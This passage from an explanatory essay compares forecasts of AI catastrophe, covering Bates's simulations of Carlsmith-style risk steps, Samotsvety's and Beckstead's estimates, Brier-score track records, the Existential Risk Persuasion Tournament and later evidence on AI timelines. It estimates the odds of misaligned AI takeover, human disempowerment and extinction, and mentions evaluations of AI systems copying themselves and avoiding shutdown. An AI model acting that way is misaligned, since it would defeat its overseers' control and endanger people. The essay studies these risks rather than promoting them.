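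Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one drew a respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. The risk came out below 3% in about half of them and at 50% or more in about 5%. Low results are common because a single low answer makes the whole product small, and later answers can't raise it because none can exceed 100%. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a final step at 100% leaves that unchanged. The headline 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across all the simulations.

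A commenter who worked for the FTX Foundation, but had no part in judging the prize, objected that the geometric mean of the odds was the wrong average for a bet. Suppose a gamble pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, and your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Your overall chance is 25%, so you would gain $5 on average by taking the gamble. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, which would lead you to refuse. The plain average of Bates's simulations was 9.65%, too high to meet even the smaller prize's threshold of 7%.

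The objection is right, given that the fund had asked for betting odds. Pooling several people's opinions, as Lifland did, is different from estimating one's own chance of winning a bet without knowing which world one is in. Also, for independent steps, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so spreading out uncertainty does not by itself reduce the risk. The 18.7% was higher than 9.65% only because Bates had averaged the answers to each step using odds.

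Another commenter questioned the mixing of respondents. If Aida gives every step 10% and Bjorn gives every step 99%, Aida's overall risk is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%. Random mixing mostly creates hypothetical respondents who agree with Aida about some steps and Bjorn about others, although Aida and Bjorn probably disagree because of one underlying difference in how they see the problem. Bates agreed that this was the strongest argument against the method, and tested it by multiplying each respondent's own answers. The plain average then rose to 17.3%, slightly above Beckstead's baseline.

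The survey is more useful for showing where people disagree. Bates's respondents gave alignment difficulty an average probability of 73%, and the 14 who called themselves experts gave it 76%. For disempowerment, the figures were 57% and 76%, the largest difference on any step. Lifland and Carlsmith also differ most on this step, so evidence about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI would help most to resolve the disagreement.

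### A sceptic inside the group

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), Sempere, one of Samotsvety's founders, put the chance of APS systems becoming feasible by 2070 at about 40% and the chance of doom at about 10%. He thought the risk was important, but considered probabilities of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes "probably just incorrect".

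Sempere's main worry was that a small, intelligent community had spent years developing the case that AGI is dangerous, while no comparable community had spent as long looking for counterarguments. He quoted an informal discussion among Samotsvety's forecasters, in which one compared the situation to Christian apologetics. People who find the case for AI risk absurd usually work on something else, so the best version of the opposing case may never be written. A fair-minded person who weighs the available arguments will then find one side stronger, whether or not it is right. Other forecasters in the discussion raised counterpoints, but Sempere still found the argument powerful.

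He also distrusted long chains of reasoning built on vague concepts. Many of the original arguments dated from the 2000s, when people imagined AI systems quite unlike those that deep learning has produced, and he was unsure which of the old worries still applied. He wrote that Carlsmith's steps may produce a low number because the method is biased, or because a catastrophe really does require several separate things to go wrong. He suggested that Samotsvety start with the probability a model gives, then estimate how likely the model is to be roughly right and what the risk would be if it weren't. For example, using invented numbers, if a model gives 40% and has an even chance of being roughly right, and the risk is 6% if it isn't, the combined estimate is 23%.

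One commenter replied that people in this community search for flaws in their own arguments more than apologists do, and that by then the debate was old enough for anyone to examine the main considerations on both sides. That weakens the analogy but does not remove the selection effect in who stays to take part. Carlsmith had admitted that the people he talked to most about AI risks were "*heavily* selected for being concerned about them". The selection effect gives no particular reason to prefer Beckstead's 15% to Samotsvety's 38%, because Beckstead had formed his view from the same reports and among many of the same people.

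## Track record, critics and later evidence

The main public reason to trust Samotsvety was its record on INFER, which compares forecasters by relative Brier scores. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes an ordinary Brier score as the average squared distance from the truth, so lower is better. In the original version, you add up the squared errors on each possible answer. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.32. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 whether or not the event happens. A relative score subtracts the crowd's score on the same question, to adjust for question difficulty. If the crowd said 60% in this example, the 80% forecast gets a relative score of 0.08 − 0.32 = −0.24.

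Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland won as a team two years running. According to Samotsvety's achievements page, they scored −0.912 in 2020, against −0.062 for the second-best team, and −3.259 in 2021, against −0.889 for the second-best team and −0.267 for INFER's "Pro Forecasters". Two Brier scores can't differ by more than 2, so −3.259 must be a total over many questions. It therefore depends on how many questions the team answered as well as how far it beat the crowd on each.

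Those three were a minority of the eleven people who answered the AI survey. Eight of the eleven list Brier scores from Good Judgment Open, which are between 21% and 37% lower than the median. Samotsvety recruited people partly because they had forecast well, so some of that lead may have been luck. But most of it was probably skill, since AI Impacts notes that being a superforecaster in one year correlated strongly with being one the next.

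The bigger problem is that Samotsvety's record, as the group has cautioned, consists mostly of questions that resolved within 12 months, whereas its AI forecasts look 20 to 78 years ahead. Data from Metaculus give a little information about forecasts made more than a year ahead. The Metaculus community's average Brier score, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always saying 50% earns 0.25, was 0.112 a month before questions resolved, 0.145 a year before and 0.133 three years before. Accuracy did not fall sharply over three years, but only 57 questions had been open that long, and they may have been easier. Nobody has comparable data for forecasts made several decades ahead.

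### The argument in the comments

One reader of the September 2022 post was puzzled that Samotsvety's 25% for AI takeover was about ten times the 2–2.5% on Metaculus. Lifland replied that people should give Metaculus little weight on this subject, because anyone can join and users have an incentive to make shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of those forecasting AI had put in as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report. Metaculus also publishes a prediction that gives its stronger forecasters more weight, but Lifland pointed out that it had scored only slightly better than the standard one.

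Another commenter said that Lifland was about as accurate as the whole Metaculus community, even though he had been trying to answer as many questions as possible. A third mentioned a running joke that a forecaster who wrongly bets against the end of the world never loses any points. When Epoch AI later combined judgement-based forecasts of AGI, it gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23 and gave Samotsvety a higher weight.

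Samotsvety's post also included Lifland's personal ranking of whose forecasts of AI catastrophe to trust:

1. individuals with great judgement who have spent a very long time on the question, such as Cotra and Carlsmith
2. Samotsvety's pooled forecasts
3. pooled forecasts from superforecasters
4. AI experts with great judgement who haven't spent long on the question

He gave little weight to anything else, including large surveys of AI researchers. He thought many of these researchers had incoherent views because they don't see forecasting powerful AI as their job. Carlsmith is at the top of the ranking, and his revised estimate, once adjusted to assume AGI, is close to Beckstead's 15%, so the ranking favours the 38% less than it seems to.

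Readers argued most about whether Samotsvety deserved to rank above superforecasters. Lifland's best evidence was their record on INFER, where he, Yagudin and Sempere held three of the top four places and no superforecaster had beaten them. He also cited two superforecasts that he had called overconfident in advance. A few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, superforecasters put the chance of no invasion at 84%, while he put it at 55%. They had also given a 14% chance that the seven-day median of COVID-19 cases would exceed 140,000 during the Delta wave, and a 2% chance that it would exceed 210,000. It peaked at about 150,000.

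These examples are weak evidence. Events with a 14% chance happen fairly often, and the 2% forecast was not wrong. A commenter who had followed the pandemic closely objected that anyone can find a few bad forecasts by an elite group, and that a fair test would use questions chosen beforehand. Lifland agreed that such a test would be better and said he would be excited to see a tournament between the two groups. But he denied picking the examples from a long list. Most superforecasts are private, and he had looked at the public ones on perhaps 25 to 50 days over several years, with only about five available at a time. The commenter later accepted that the Delta forecast counted somewhat in Lifland's favour.

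One superforecaster said that superforecasters have little incentive to study every question in depth. This commenter thought Samotsvety was close to an ideal group, but said it lacked the diversity of Metaculus and Good Judgment and their more sophisticated methods of combining forecasts. By this account, Samotsvety's advantage was effort, which should help with a subject that takes weeks of reading but doesn't guarantee the right answer.

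Another reader asked what AI researchers could say that would change the forecasters' minds. Lifland gave an 80% chance of something like AGI by 2100. A survey alone would lower his estimate to 70% only if researchers put the chance at about 25% and their answers were fairly coherent, or at about 10% if their answers were still very incoherent. Yagudin had shifted somewhat towards longer timelines and lower risk after a recent survey surprised him. Only 17% of the language researchers surveyed thought that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve any important problem in their field.

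One commenter wanted a version that people could cite where credentials matter, perhaps on an established institution's website. Lifland said he disliked "academic credentialist culture" but offered to help with funding and review if someone else wanted to write it. The Future Fund does not appear to have responded publicly to the forecasts, and nobody in the discussion of its prize seems to have cited them.

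### The persuasion tournament

While Samotsvety and Beckstead were preparing their numbers, the Forecasting Research Institute was putting similar questions to a much larger group. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who made their own forecasts, then debated them in teams and revised them. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so it also asked participants to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and rewarded those who came closest.

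The table gives median answers about AI. The last two rows come from a smaller survey, conducted after the tournament, that defined AGI in almost the same words as the FTX Foundation.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
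| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The tournament's outcomes are narrower than Samotsvety's. It counted AI as causing extinction if fewer than 5,000 people survived. An AI that took power permanently but left most people alive would count towards Samotsvety's 25% and 38%, but not towards any figure in this table. Participants who doubted extinction often argued that an AI would have no reason to hunt down people in deserts, jungles and remote islands. That argument gives no reason to doubt a takeover. Lifland also separates takeover from extinction. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, he put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, because it would have to give up so little to keep people alive.

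This difference explains only a small part of the gap. If half of all takeovers ended in extinction, Samotsvety's 25% would still imply a 12.5% chance of extinction, more than thirty times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The superforecasters were also much less worried than Beckstead, whose 15% is five times their highest figure for extinction given AGI. The Future Fund had wanted superforecasters to act as independent judges, and these results suggest that they would have found even the fund's baseline too high.

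The superforecasters also expected AGI much later. Under the FTX-style definition, the median superforecaster gave it a 13% chance by 2070, while Samotsvety gave 32% by 2042 and Beckstead 20% by 2043. But the superforecasters' answers depended heavily on the question, since they gave "advanced AI", under another definition, an even chance by 2060.

The composition of the two groups probably affected the results. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some participants complained of low effort, and one recalled a teammate who said humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, found that many of his peers suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He also found that discussion was spread too thinly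 over 59 questions to change their minds.

When someone asked how to reconcile the tournament's figures with Samotsvety's, one commenter favoured the tournament for its larger sample and its incentives for accuracy. The commenter also guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about AI for longer and knew more about it.

### More debate, little agreement

The institute tested whether more discussion would help. In April and May 2023, it brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Lifland and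 Beckstead both commented on the report before it came out.

The institute had chosen the participants because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how common each view is. The definition of catastrophe was again narrow, covering only extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million.

The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried group 88%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They gave similar chances of AI causing extinction, a huge fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, with the worried group at 40% and the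 sceptics at 30%.

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, many sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps. The worried group started from the history of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct. Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI capable of copying itself, avoiding shutdown and similar actions, but the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. People may therefore still disagree widely about the risk even after several years of evidence about AI.

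### How the tournament's short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including four about AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probabilities participants had given to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
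| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. This is a good reason to discount their 13% probability of AGI by 2070, and it supports Lifland's suspicion that generalists who hadn't studied AI would forecast it badly. However, four related results are a small sample, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that assumed no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

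The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate on the short-term questions had different views about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This suggests that skill at forecasting the next one to three years doesn't lead people to any particular view of AI catastrophe. The result weakens the argument for Samotsvety's 38% based on the group's record, and equally weakens any argument for a low number based on superforecasters' reputation.

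### What has happened to timelines

Since the FTX definition of AGI is based on AI replacing human labour, the most relevant tests measure how much paid work AI can do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and measured how often their work was judged at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

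AI still fails at most of these projects, and the index leaves out physical work and jobs that must be done in a particular place. The FTX definition also requires a profound transformation of the world, which could come well after AI can do the work. AGI in that sense had not arrived by December 2026. But Samotsvety's 20-year window has almost 16 years left, and a sixteenfold improvement in 13 months is much more likely if AGI will arrive by 2042 than if it won't. If it were five times as likely, for example, Bayes' rule would raise Samotsvety's 32% to 70% and Beckstead's 20% to 56%.

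Both forecasts now look too low, and Samotsvety's was closer. That is only modest evidence that the group forecasts AI better than Beckstead. Even if AGI arrives by 2042, Samotsvety's 32% will have been just 1.6 times Beckstead's 20%. If it doesn't, Beckstead will have given the correct outcome about 1.2 times the probability that Samotsvety did.

People who work on AI risk now expect AGI sooner than either forecast implied. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, were surveyed before the event. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy by 2033. That is eight years earlier than the average 50% date in Samotsvety's 2023 update, though the definitions differ. Researchers outside this circle have been much more doubtful. In a 2023 survey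 of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, the middle half of 50% dates for full automation ranged from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

Lifland's timelines have also shortened. In 2022 he gave transformative AI a 10–15% chance within ten years. He later helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, and told AXRP that around the time of its publication in 2025 his median for AGI was about 2031. He remains very uncertain. In early 2026, he gave an 80% chance that superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) would arrive between 2028 and 2165. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, has moved in the other direction, from a median of 2028 when it came out to around 2030 later.

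### What has happened to the risk estimates

Faster progress raises the overall risk even for someone who hasn't changed their mind about how dangerous AGI would be. Beckstead's 2022 estimates put the overall risk from AGI by 2070 at about 6%. If AGI by then were 95% likely, the overall risk would be 14% using his 15% estimate of the risk if AGI arrives, and 36% using Samotsvety's 38%. The gap between 15% and 38% would stay the same, because both are conditional on AGI arriving.

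Faster progress could also make AGI itself more dangerous by leaving less time to prepare. At the February 2026 summit, people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). The median estimate of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The median happens to match Samotsvety's 25% for a misaligned AI takeover, but the summit's question covered any cause. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which wouldn't necessarily make the future bad.

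The match only weakly supports Samotsvety, because it may reflect the selection effect that worried Sempere. One critic of the survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of views.

Forecasters can extend trends in AI's abilities, but they have no similar trend for estimating the chance that AI will share human goals. Lifland said in the interview that he was "generally confused" about how likely alignment was to go well. For *AI 2027*, he and his co-authors built numerical models of when AI would automate coding and how quickly superintelligence would follow. For the AI's goals, they listed the possibilities, argued about them and wrote down what seemed most plausible. He had since tried a very simple model based on how much computation a company spends on alignment and how well its leaders make decisions. He thought a better model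 would first need a way, which nobody had, to work out which goals a given kind of training produces.
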